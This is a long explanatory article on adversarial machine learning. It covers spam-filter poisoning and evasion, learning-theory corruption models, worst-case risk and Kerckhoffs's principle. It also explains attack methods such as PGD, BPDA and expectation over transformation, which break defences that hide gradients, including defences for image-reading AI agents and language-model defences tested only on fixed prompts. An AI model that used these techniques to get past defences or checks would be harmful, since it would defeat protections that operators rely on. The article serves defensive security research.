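# Why security analyses of machine learning assume adaptive attackers: poisoning, evasion and worst-case guarantees

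## Poisoning, evasion and three ways an attacker can adapt

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. A developer builds such a system by training a model on collected data, then uses the model on new inputs. An attacker can interfere at either stage. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to the trained model so that the model makes a mistake on it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) also distinguish between attacks at training and at deployment in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They put attacks that extract private information from a model in a separate category.

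Researchers who analyse poisoning and evasion usually assume an attacker who adapts. In experiments, this attacker studies the defence and then builds an attack against it. In learning theory, the attacker usually looks at the training data before deciding what to corrupt. Both are strong assumptions, and real attackers may be lazier or worse informed.

### Learning when nobody interferes

Standard learning theory assumes a fixed source of examples. For a spam filter, the source is the stream of email that reaches an organisation, and each example is an email with its correct label, "spam" or "ham" (legitimate mail). The theory treats the training emails and the emails the filter later classifies as independent draws from the same probability distribution, D.

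The error rate of a filter h is then the probability that it mislabels a fresh draw:

error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], with x drawn from D,

where c(x) is the correct label of email x. A training algorithm succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a filter whose error rate is at most ε, for small numbers ε and δ that the user picks. Theorists call this probably approximately correct learning, or PAC learning. The same assumption justifies ordinary testing. A developer sets aside some emails, measures the error on them, and expects a similar error in use because both sets come from D.

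Learning is easier when training and test examples come from the same distribution. Kearns and Li observe in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that a learner can then ignore examples that almost never appear in training, because they will almost never appear in use either. This reasoning fails if a spammer can send one rare kind of email all day, because that kind of email is then common in use.

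### How an attacker reaches a spam filter

SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, illustrates both points of entry. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, describes how it works. For each word, SpamBayes calculates the share of spam emails and the share of legitimate emails (ham) that contain it. The word's raw spam score is the first share divided by the sum of the two. A word that occurs in 10% of spam and 1% of ham scores 0.10/0.11, or about 0.91. The filter smooths these scores and combines those of the most informative words into a message score between 0 and 1. By default it labels a message ham up to 0.15, spam above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

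In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the message. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers learned to add "non-spam" words to their emails and to break up incriminating words with stray punctuation. The filter's word scores stay the same, but the altered message gets a lower total.

Poisoning changes the word scores. In what Nelson and colleagues call a dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails stuffed with ordinary English words, up to an entire dictionary of 98,568. The organisation retrains its filter every week or so, and its training data now includes these emails, correctly labelled as spam. Suppose the word "gasket" occurs in 10 of 5,000 ham emails and in none of 5,000 spam emails, so its raw score is 0. After training on 101 attack emails that contain it, the word occurs in 101 of 5,101 spam emails, or about 2%, against 0.2%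 of ham, and its raw score rises to about 0.91. The same happens to thousands of other words at once, so legitimate mail starts to look like spam. In the experiments of Nelson and colleagues, adding 101 attack emails to a training set of 10,000 was enough to leave most users with no reason to keep the filter on.

### Threat models

A claim that a filter is secure means little without a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget.

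An attacker may want to ruin accuracy in general or may have a narrower goal. A targeted attack aims at a particular input or a particular wrong output. A backdoor is a behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For instance, a backdoored email filter might pass any email that contains a certain odd phrase. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by what they know. White-box attackers know everything about the system, black-box attackers know little or nothing about its inner workings, and grey-box attackers fall in between. An attacker may have access to the training data, the inputs, the model itself, or only the answers that the model returns. The attacker's budget is the limit on what they may change, such as the share of training examples or the size of a change to an input.

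Here are two threat models for the spam filter. The poisoner comes from Nelson and colleagues, and the evader from Dalvi and colleagues.

| | A rival contractor who poisons | A spammer who evades |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Keep a competitor's bid out of the victim's inbox | Get an advertisement into the inbox |
| Knowledge | How the filter learns, and some of the words in the bid | The trained filter in full, including its word statistics |
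| Access | Can send emails that enter training as spam; controls their text but not their headers | Can edit his own messages before sending them |
| Budget | A number of emails, for example 300 beside 5,000 clean ones | Edits that cost less than he gains by getting through |

Each entry in such a table can change the result. When the contractor in the experiment could guess only 30% of the words in the bid, the attack still changed the filter's label on 60% of the target emails, and better guesses raised that share. How large an attack appears also depends on whether its budget is measured in messages or words. Nelson and colleagues concede that when their dictionary emails made up 2% of the messages, they held about seven times as many words as the whole original data set.

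Dalvi and colleagues model the spammer's budget differently, by assigning a cost to each edit. The spammer then looks for the lowest-cost set of edits that changes the verdict from "spam" to "ham". He makes those edits only if they cost less than the message is worth to him, and he stops well before the email becomes useless for selling. Work on images more often sets a hard cap on how far the altered picture may differ from the original.

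### Three meanings of "adaptive"

The word "adaptive" is a source of confusion, because researchers use it for at least three different advantages that an attacker may have.

**Knowing the defence.** Suppose the organisation adopts a defence that Nelson and colleagues propose, in which the operator measures how much each email would damage the filter and refuses to train on it if the damage is large. An attacker who uses a static attack, one fixed in advance and reused unchanged against every defence, keeps sending the same dictionary emails, and the test rejects them. An adaptive attacker knows the test and looks for emails that pass it and still do harm. In the taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues, this is a white-box attacker whose knowledge includes the defence. Nelson and colleagues were aware that attackers can adapt to detection generally. They wrote that an attacker could adjust the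 emails to get past checks on length or word use, and chose not to pursue that arms race.

**Seeing the training sample.** Learning theorists usually use "adaptive" in a different sense, for an attacker who sees the actual training sample before corrupting it. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this sample-adaptive adversary with an oblivious adversary, who can only replace the distribution D with a corrupted one before anyone draws the sample. In the spam filter example, the oblivious adversary is a stranger who knows what business email generally looks like, and the sample-adaptive adversary is an insider who has read the archive that the filter will train on.

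An attacker can have one of these advantages without the other. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) describes a setting in which even the oblivious adversary knows the learner's algorithm and the true distribution, and lacks only the knowledge of which examples were drawn. Security researchers would call this adversary adaptive because it knows the algorithm, although learning theorists call it oblivious.

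**Reacting to the system's answers.** A spammer with no inside knowledge can open an account that the filter protects, send himself a message, see whether it reaches the inbox, edit it and try again. This requires only query access, the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Spammers across the industry also adapt in this way, but more slowly, by changing their habits after each new filter. Dalvi and colleagues argue that this differs from the ordinary drift of data over time because the change depends on the classifier.

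Which sense of "adaptive" matters depends on the question. Whether a published defence survives, for images, language models or poisoned data, depends mostly on attackers who know the defence. For language models, attackers who search by trial and error matter as well. The theorems on the value of adaptivity concern attackers who see the sample. Evidence about real criminals is relevant to knowing the defence and reacting to its answers, since people can do both without ever seeing a company's training data. A result about one sense does not apply to the others. For example, a proof that seeing the sample gives an attacker no advantage would not show that a filter is safe from an attacker who has read its detection rule.

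### Four ways to corrupt 1,000 emails

Learning theory describes a poisoner's access and budget with a corruption model, a rule for what may happen to the training sample. Four corruption models are common, and they have very different consequences for the same sample. They can be compared on a sample of 1,000 emails with a corruption rate η of 5%.

*Random label noise* involves no adversary. Every email keeps its text, and each label flips with probability 5%, independently of the rest. About 50 labels end up wrong, and the number falls between 36 and 64 in roughly 95% of samples. A newsletter and a contractor's bid are equally likely to be mislabeled.

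*Huber contamination* lets an oblivious adversary choose what the bad emails look like. The sample consists of independent draws from the mixture

(1 − η)D + ηE,

where E is any distribution of labelled emails that the adversary likes. On average 950 emails are genuine and 50 come from E. The adversary could put all the weight of E on a single dictionary email with the label "spam", and the sample would then hold about 50 copies of it. But the adversary must fix E beforehand, and cannot respond to the genuine emails that turn up.

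With *malicious noise*, the sample arrives one email at a time. Each email has an independent 5% chance of being handed to the adversary, who may put anything in its place. Otherwise, the learner gets the genuine email with its correct label. The adversary therefore controls about 50 of the 1,000 emails but can't choose which ones. The adversary knows only what has arrived so far, so an adversary who gets to replace the 700th email can tailor the replacement to the previous 699 but not to the 300 that follow.

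Under *nasty noise*, also called strong contamination, the adversary reads all 1,000 emails, picks about 50, and replaces them with anything. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition in which the exact number varies as it would with coin flips, while Blanc, Lange and colleagues fix the limit at 5%, which is 50 emails here.

Choosing which emails to replace makes the adversary more powerful because it allows deletion. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 emails are legitimate messages from one supplier, and that nothing else in the sample shows that such messages are legitimate. Under malicious noise, the coins select two of the 40 on average, so the adversary can add imitations labelled "spam", but about 38 genuine messages remain to contradict them. Under nasty noise, the adversary can replace all 40 and ten other emails. Blanc,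 Huang and colleagues separate the power to remove examples from the power to see everything. They also define strong malicious noise, in which the adversary sees the full sample and every coin flip before acting, but the coins still determine which examples it can replace.

The four models can be ordered so that each adversary can imitate the previous one. Random label noise is Huber contamination in which E is D with every label reversed. An adversary with malicious noise can reproduce Huber contamination by drawing from E whenever the coin lands heads. A nasty adversary can reproduce malicious noise by tossing the coins itself, corrupting only the emails they select, and choosing each corruption without using later emails in the sample. An algorithm that withstands nasty noise therefore withstands the other three at the same rate. Whether each successive model allows more damage is a harder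 question, which this ordering does not settle.

Real poisoning attackers do not match any of these models exactly. An outsider who sends emails to a spam filter can add emails but cannot delete other people's. Blanc, Lange and colleagues model this as additive noise, where the adversary sees n clean examples and adds nη/(1 − η) more. With 950 clean emails and a noise rate η of 5%, the adversary can add 50. They note that security researchers commonly call this data poisoning. The contractor described by Nelson and colleagues is weaker still, because all his emails are labeled as spam in training. Nasty noise is closer to an insider who can edit the archive.

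The classic work on these models is also limited to an adversary who wants to raise the overall error rate, as *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) points out. The contractor, however, wants to block one email and may be happy for the filter to work perfectly on everything else.

### Where the study of such attackers came from

Statisticians studied corrupted data long before anyone attacked a learning system. In 1960 John Tukey drew attention to how badly some conventional methods fail when data depart slightly from their assumptions. Four years later, in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, Huber studied how to estimate the centre of a normal distribution mixed with a small share of another distribution, a model now named after him. He found estimators between the mean and the median that are the most robust in a precise sense. This work was concerned with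 bad measurements, and it used the worst case to cover whatever errors might have occurred.

Valiant's *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (1985) introduced the adversary to learning theory. It allowed a fixed chance of error on each example and let the error be of any kind. Kearns and Li describe this adversary as having unlimited computing power and knowing the target, the distribution and the current state of the learning algorithm. They kept it mainly to account for faulty teachers and unreliable transmission equipment, rather than deliberate attacks. They thought it odd to demand algorithms that work for any distribution of data while assuming that the errors are well behaved. They also mentioned a stronger adversary that modifies a fixed fraction of the whole sample, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz defined in 2002 as nasty noise.

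Spam filters face real opponents. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues treated filtering as a game in which a classifier and an adversary each respond to the other, and tested the idea on email. In 2006 researchers demonstrated poisoning attacks on software that generates signatures for computer worms, and in 2008 on spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found ways to compute evasion attacks on neural networks, and research on the subject then grew quickly.

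Theoretical and practical papers now cite each other. Lechner and colleagues prove that a learnable problem can become unlearnable when the attacker can see the sample. They give security as a reason for studying this question, and cite work on backdoors, evasion and the poisoning of data sets collected from the web.

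## Why guarantees for random errors fail against an attacker

A test on held-out email shows how often a spam filter errs on mail that nobody has tailored to it. But a spammer can search for messages on which the filter fails. Researchers therefore distinguish between average risk and worst-case risk.

### Average risk and worst-case risk

Let L(h(x), y) be the loss when a model h receives an input x with correct label y. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The average risk is

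average risk(h) = E[L(h(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D,

where E denotes the expected value. With this simple loss, average risk is just the error rate. For worst-case risk, an attacker may replace each input x with any sufficiently similar input x′:

worst-case risk(h) = E[max L(h(x′), y)], with the maximum over all x′ such that d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Here d measures the size of a change, and ε is the attacker's budget rather than a target error rate. For an image, d might be the largest change to any one pixel. The maximum is inside the expected value because the attacker picks the most damaging change for each input separately. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) calls this quantity the adversarial risk. This risk equals the average risk when the budget is zero.

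Even this formula uses a randomly drawn original input, but a spammer can choose what he writes. Suppose a filter errs on one email in 10,000. It makes about 100 mistakes on a million ordinary emails. But a spammer who has found one message that gets through can send it a million times, and the filter then makes a million mistakes. Finding that message takes about 10,000 attempts if he tries messages at random, and fewer if he uses the filter's answers to guide his search.

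Testing can easily miss such a weakness. A developer who checks 1,000 random emails has about a 90% chance of seeing no mistakes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme example, in which a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion. The paper treats this as a reason to study the worst case even when nobody is attacking. If a capable adversary searches for failures and finds none, random inputs are unlikely to cause one either.

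Worst-case risk is much harder to measure, however. A few hundred or a thousand random inputs are enough to estimate average risk, but measuring worst-case risk requires finding the most damaging change to each input, which is usually infeasible to do exactly. Researchers instead run the best attacks they have, which gives only a lower bound on the risk, so a low figure may mean either that the model is robust or that the attack was poor.

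### Ten thousand small changes

A linear model shows why random noise is a poor substitute for an attacker. The model multiplies each coordinate of the input by a weight, adds the results to get a score and compares the score with a threshold. For example, the input might have 10,000 coordinates, all with weight 1, and a disturbance might change each coordinate by either +ε or −ε.

If coin flips decide the signs, most of the changes cancel. The expected shift in the score is zero, and its standard deviation is ε times the square root of 10,000, or 100ε. An attacker who wants a higher score makes every sign positive and raises the score by 10,000ε, although no coordinate changes by more than it did under the random noise. If the weights differ, the attacker gives each change the sign of the corresponding weight. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy,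 2014) points out that the shift is then ε times the average magnitude of the weights times the number of coordinates.

Suppose that an input scores 1,000ε below the threshold. Random signs would need to shift the score by ten standard deviations, which has a chance of less than one in a billion trillion. The attacker can produce the same shift with a tenth of the budget. A developer who had tested the model with random noise would not have seen this weakness.

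Goodfellow and his co-authors tested this on a trained linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. It made errors on 1.6% of ordinary images. When they shifted each pixel by 0.25 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in the most damaging direction, the error rate rose to 99%. People can still read the altered digits.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether training on random noise would protect a neural network. Without any protection, the network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. After training on images with random changes of ±ε to each pixel, a similar network still misclassified 86.2%. Training on attacked images instead reduced this to 17.9%. They explain that random changes have an average effect of zero on any weighted sum, so training on them rarely gives the network a difficult example.

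The gap between random and chosen changes grows with the number of input dimensions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared the smallest chosen change that alters a classifier's answer with the noise needed in a random direction. For inputs with d dimensions, the noise has to be roughly √d times as large. They proved this for linear classifiers, and for nonlinear ones if the boundary between the classes does not curve too much. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already reported a ratio of 15 or more for one linear classifier with 2,500 dimensions.

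Attackers with only partial control keep much of this advantage. Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker limited to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions. This attacker needs a change about ten times as large as the smallest one that would work with full control. With a million dimensions, noise in a single random direction would have to be about a thousand times as large as that minimum.

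### A limit on learning from corrupted data

Random errors in training data cancel out in a similar way, but a poisoner can prevent this. Kearns and Li proved a limit on how well any algorithm can learn under malicious noise, in which an adversary controls each training example with probability η. A simplified version of their argument uses only two possible target functions and one disputed input.

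Suppose the correct labelling of email is one of two rules, f₀ and f₁. They agree on every message except a contractor's standard bid, x\*, which is ham under f₀ and spam under f₁. Let p be the fraction of genuine mail that is copies of this bid. The adversary knows which rule is correct. Whenever it gets to replace an example, it inserts a copy of the bid with the wrong label.

Genuine copies of the bid then make up a share (1 − η)p of the training data, and false copies make up a share η. The two shares are equal if

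(1 − η)p = η, or p = η/(1 − η).

In that case the bid appears in the learner's data labelled "ham" and "spam" equally often, whichever rule is correct. The rest of the data is also the same under both rules, so the learner cannot tell which one is correct. Whichever label it gives the bid is wrong under one of the two rules, and its error rate under that rule is p = η/(1 − η).

With η = 10%, this is about 11%. In a sample of 1,000 emails, the adversary controls about 100, and the other 900 include about 100 genuine copies of the bid. The learner therefore sees 100 copies marked "ham", 100 marked "spam" and 800 other emails. A larger sample does not help because the proportions stay the same, and neither does more computing power. Equivalently, as Kearns and Li state it, a learner can guarantee an error below ε only if the malicious noise rate is below ε/(1 + ε).

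The adversary in this argument inserts the same false example every time without looking at the sample, so an oblivious adversary under Huber contamination could do the same. It causes the damage by choosing what the errors look like.

Nasty noise allows the adversary to change genuine examples of its choice, which raises the limit to 2η. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) proved this, and *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) outlines the argument, which again uses a single input. Suppose the bid makes up 20% of genuine mail. Among 1,000 emails there are about 200 copies, and an adversary with a rate of 10% can relabel 100 of them. The learner again sees 100 copies marked "ham" and 100 marked "spam", but a mistake about the bid now affects 20% of the mail.

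Random label noise has no such limit. If each label flips with probability 10%, about 90 of every 100 copies of the bid keep the correct label, and a majority vote recovers it. Even at a rate of 40%, about 600 of 1,000 copies are right, and more data makes the majority more reliable. Blanc, Huang and colleagues note that many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy at any noise rate below one half.

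These limits assume that the learner gives each input a fixed label. A filter could instead flip a coin for every copy of the disputed bid, and would then be wrong about half of the copies under either rule. Blanc worked out the best error rates that such randomised predictions can achieve:

| Corruption at rate η | Best error with fixed labels | At η = 10% | Best error with randomised labels | At η = 10% |
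|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | Near 0 for many learners, given enough data | Near 0 | Near 0 for many learners, given enough data | Near 0 |
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) | 11.1% | Half of η/(1 − η) | 5.6% |
| Nasty noise | 2η | 20% | 1.5η, or η if the learner knows the distribution of inputs | 15% or 10% |

Blanc considers the limits for fixed labels unsatisfactory because they depend on a single input that appears very often. If no input is that common, a filter with fixed labels can do about as well as a randomised one. The exact constants therefore matter less than the fact that an adversary can force an error proportional to η, while random label noise at the same rate does not.

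### Who chooses last

An attacker can choose the most damaging input or change only if the model already exists. Security researchers consider this realistic because the defender usually has to act first. Once a company deploys a filter or a researcher publishes a defence, anyone can study it for as long as they like, using methods its designer never saw.

An example from Meunier and colleagues shows how much the order can matter. The inputs are points on a line. Half belong to class A and lie at 0. The rest belong to class B and are split equally between −1 and +1. The attacker may move any point by up to 1. The defender can choose either a rule that answers B for points below −½ or one that answers B for points above +½. Without an attack, each rule misclassifies a quarter of the points.

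The attacker always moves the points of class B to 0, where both rules answer A. This makes half of all answers wrong. The attacker must also decide which way to move the points of class A, and the result depends on the defender's rule:

| Share of wrong answers | Attacker moves class A to −1 | Attacker moves class A to +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender answers B on the far left | 100% | 50% |
| Defender answers B on the far right | 50% | 100% |

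With the same rules, attacks and budget, the share of wrong answers depends on who has to commit first. If the defender does, the attacker picks the matching direction and every answer is wrong. Only half of the answers are wrong when the attacker has to commit first, because the defender then picks the other rule.

Testing a new defence against a collection of old attacks in effect makes the attacker commit first. The designer knows the attacks and can adjust the defence until it withstands them, so the test gives the 50% figure when the system's users may face the 100% figure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) objects to this practice in research on language models, where many developers test defences on fixed sets of prompts that worked against earlier models.

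A better guarantee would also cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. Cryptographers achieve this by limiting how much computation the attacker can use, not which methods. A typical definition covers every attacker whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Nasr and colleagues want evaluations of machine learning to assume attackers with similarly large amounts of computing power. They consider a cipher secure if breaking it would take more computation than current technology can deliver, so they don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day.

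Guarantees of this kind are hard to establish by experiment. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) observes that one successful attack shows that a defence fails, while its designer has to show that no attack can succeed.

Updating a defense frequently shortens the time for which an attack works, but the attacker still moves last in each round. For example, the operator of a spam filter can retrain it when a new kind of spam appears. The spammer can then study the retrained filter, and the messages that got through before the update have already reached their readers.

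A defender can also reduce the attacker's advantage by being unpredictable. If the defender in the example flips a coin between the two rules for every input, each attack on class A works half of the time, and 75% of the answers are wrong instead of 100%. This works even if the attacker knows the odds, as long as the attacker can't predict each flip. Meunier and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of such games, it doesn't matter whether the attacker or the defender chooses first if both can randomise optimally.

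### Kerckhoffs's principle

The assumption that the attacker knows the defence comes from military cryptography. Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without harm. The third is that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will.

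Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to refer to the material parts of the system, such as tables, code dictionaries and machines, rather than the key. An army has to distribute these to many people and might lose a copy in any battle, even if nobody betrays it. He wanted the army to adopt a method that its schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy.

Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries thought a cipher only had to last three or four hours, because wartime orders soon lose their value. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages stay sensitive for longer, and that an enemy who has deciphered one message can immediately read every later one in the same key. Attacks on a machine-learning model can be just as reusable. For example, a spammer can keep sending one message that passes the filter every time.

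*Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version of the principle, that a system's security must depend only on the choice of its keys and everything else counts as public knowledge. The mathematician Claude Shannon put it more briefly as "the enemy knows the system". Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, add that people who cite the principle often forget the requirement that the key be replaceable. Users can replace a leaked key much more easily than a whole design.

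Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They let a defender keep a small amount of information secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers that the model draws afresh for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector that the defender adds to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

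A model's weights are a doubtful secret by this standard, because replacing them means training a new model and the attacker may not need them. Goodfellow and colleagues report that models with different designs, trained on different data, often make mistakes on the same altered inputs. An attacker can therefore prepare such inputs on their own model and try them on the hidden one.

The operator of a spam filter that rejects damaging training emails should assume that spammers know the rejection test, because the test is part of the design. The operator could reasonably keep secret which emails it uses to measure the damage, provided that it draws a new set each time. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a claim of security should still hold if the design gets out, but nobody has to publish their design.

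### What the assumption costs

Planning for the strongest attacker can make a guarantee impossible. In the example with points on a line, the attacker can move every point to 0, where nothing distinguishes class A from class B, so no rule can be right more than half the time.

Minimizing worst-case risk can also reduce accuracy. A rule that answers B for every point more than ½ away from 0 makes no mistakes when there is no attack, but it is always wrong under attack. A rule that always answers A is wrong on about half of the points with or without an attack, so it is useless even though its worst-case risk is as low as possible. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* describes a similar conflict for linear classifiers. It constructs a task on which any linear classifier that makes no mistakes in the absence of an attack is vulnerable to very small chosen changes.

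In poisoning, whether a problem looks solvable can depend on the assumed adversary. Blanc, Huang and colleagues constructed learning problems that an efficient algorithm can solve to high accuracy under malicious noise. Under nasty noise, no efficient algorithm reaches 51% accuracy on the same problems, even if the noise rate is many times lower. The researchers call the problems artificial, and the proof relies on a standard cryptographic assumption and a fixed input distribution. But a developer who required protection against nasty noise would have to abandon these problems, even if the only expected attackers were limited to malicious noise.

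Existing defences against evasion also fall well short of ordinary accuracy. Athalye and colleagues tested several on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The best, which trained the network on attacked images, classified 47% of the photographs correctly under attack. An ordinary network gets about 95% right without an attack.

Overestimating the attacker can also make a model less accurate. Goodfellow and colleagues compared training on attacked images with penalizing large weights. The penalty in effect assumes that an attacker can do more damage than is possible. Training on attacked images worked well when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.25. The penalty was already too strong at a setting of 0.0025, a hundredth as large, and the network's error on its own training data never fell below 5%.

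Training on attacked images does not always reduce accuracy, though. In the same experiments, it lowered a network's error rate on ordinary handwritten digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. The paper predicts lower accuracy for models that are too simple to fit their training data, because the attacks make a task that is already hard for them even harder.

How much of this burden is justified depends on the purpose of the analysis. Carlini and colleagues expect a spam detector whose attackers have no direct access to the model to need very different tests from a self-driving car's vision system, where the aim is to find the worst that could happen. But they see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, because resisting such an attacker is the bare minimum and does not suggest that the defence will withstand anyone else.

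## Evasion attacks designed against a known defence

Most of the evidence on attackers who know the defence comes from image classifiers. The usual test set is CIFAR-10, whose photographs are 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so a photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. In the most common threat model, the attacker may change every number by up to 8, a limit that papers write as 8/255. An altered image that the model misclassifies is called an adversarial example.

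### Searching with the gradient

An attacker who has the model can treat evasion as an optimisation problem. The attacker chooses a loss L(x, y) that grows as the model becomes more wrong about an image x with correct label y, then looks for the permitted change to the image that raises the loss most. To guide the search, the attacker uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each of the image's 3,072 numbers were increased slightly on its own. Developers also use gradients to train a network, but they adjust its weights to lower the loss, while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

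The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at a random point within the budget and repeats the update

x_new = Proj(x_old + α · sign(∇L(x_old, y))),

where ∇L is the gradient, "sign" reduces each of its entries to +1 or −1, and α is the step size. Proj moves any number that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. Suppose a colour value is originally 100, so that it has to stay between 92 and 108. If the search starts there with a step size of 2 and the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and then remains at 108. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 such steps per image. The attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used on handwritten digits takes only one.

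PGD looks for the most damaging change within a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner (2017) instead looked for the smallest change that fools the model. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write their objective as

maximise L(x′, y) − λ · ‖x′ − x‖ over all images x′,

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the change and λ is a price per unit of change. If λ is too high, the search settles on a tiny change that does not fool the model. If it is too low, the search finds a change that works but is larger than necessary. The attacker tries different values of λ, halving the range each time, until the smallest successful change emerges. Like the spammer of Dalvi and colleagues, this attacker looks for the cheapest edit that changes the verdict.

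### Defences that hide the gradient

Both methods need a useful gradient, and many defences destroy it, sometimes intentionally and sometimes without their designers noticing. Athalye and colleagues call the result obfuscated gradients. The model may be as easy to fool as before, but the usual gradient-based attacks no longer find its weaknesses.

A common cause is a processing step with no usable gradient. For example, a defence might compress each image before classifying it, to try to remove the attacker's small changes. Compression involves rounding, and most small changes to a number leave its rounded value the same. Suppose a step rounds a colour value to the nearest 10, and the model multiplies the result by 3 to get a score. Values of 43 and 43.1 both round to 40 and give a score of 120, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to move in.

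Athalye and colleagues get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the model to get an output, and the backward pass works back from the output to find how each input number affects it. The attacker leaves the forward pass unchanged but, in the backward pass, replaces the rounding with a smooth function that behaves similarly. For a defence that changes the image only slightly, the simplest choice is a function that returns its input unchanged, which has a slope of 1. In the example, the attacker then gets a gradient of 3 and raises the value step by step. When the value reaches 46, it rounds to 50 and the score jumps to 150.

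The substitute gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack often needs more steps than usual. Athalye and colleagues also tried using the smooth function on both the forward and backward passes, which amounts to attacking a different model. This failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

Randomness hides gradients in another way. Some defences shift, resize or add noise to each image at random. The gradient then varies from run to run, and a change that works for one random draw may fail for the next. The remedy, expectation over transformation or EOT, is to average the gradient over many draws:

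∇E[L] ≈ (∇L₁ + ∇L₂ + … + ∇Lₙ)/n,

where each Lᵢ is the loss for one draw of the defence's randomness. Suppose the gradient for a certain colour value is +5 on half of the draws and −3 on the other half. An attacker who uses one draw per step moves the value up and down equally often and makes no progress. The average is +1, so an attacker who averages 100 draws moves it up about 99% of the time.

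Other defences run an optimisation loop on each image, for instance to move it closer to natural-looking images. Gradients passed through many rounds of this loop tend to become enormous or vanish. Attackers can avoid this by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

These adaptations still work. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests simple defences for AI agents that act on images of web-shop pages. Against an attacker who did not know the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. An attacker who knew the defence reduced accuracy to 8.3% by using BPDA against the compression, and to 12.1% by averaging over only two draws of the noise per step.

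Athalye and colleagues list several signs in test results that gradients are hidden. A multi-step attack may do worse than a single-step one, or an attack that ignores the gradient may beat one that uses it. Random search may find adversarial examples where PGD finds none. A larger perturbation budget may fail to raise the attack success rate. The clearest sign is an attack that fails even with an unlimited budget, because the attacker could then replace the whole image with a picture of something else. In each case the attack is malfunctioning, so its failure is not evidence that the model is robust.

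### The record from 2017 to 2020

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and bypassed all of them. At that time, almost nobody who proposed a defence tested it with an adaptive attack. They also ran tests with attackers unaware of the detector, but only to show that some detectors failed even then. Carlini and colleagues report that the two regret not making this explicit, and ask other researchers not to cite the study as support for such tests.

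The following year, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers all claimed that the defences withstood attackers with full access to the model, but offered no proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Using the techniques above, Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9%. The seventh, a defence for handwritten digits, kept 55% accuracy. The other two used forms of adversarial training, which means training on attacked images.

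By Tramèr and colleagues' count, the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Almost all had been tested with attacks that their designers called adaptive. The team nevertheless circumvented every defence and cut its accuracy well below the published figure. Most of the defences added no robustness. The team contacted all of the designers. One group did not reply, and the rest agreed that the attacks worked.

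Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample is not random. However, they fixed the list before they knew the results, and they report on every defence they selected. They accept that some of the underlying ideas might help in another form, but object that the original tests could not show this.

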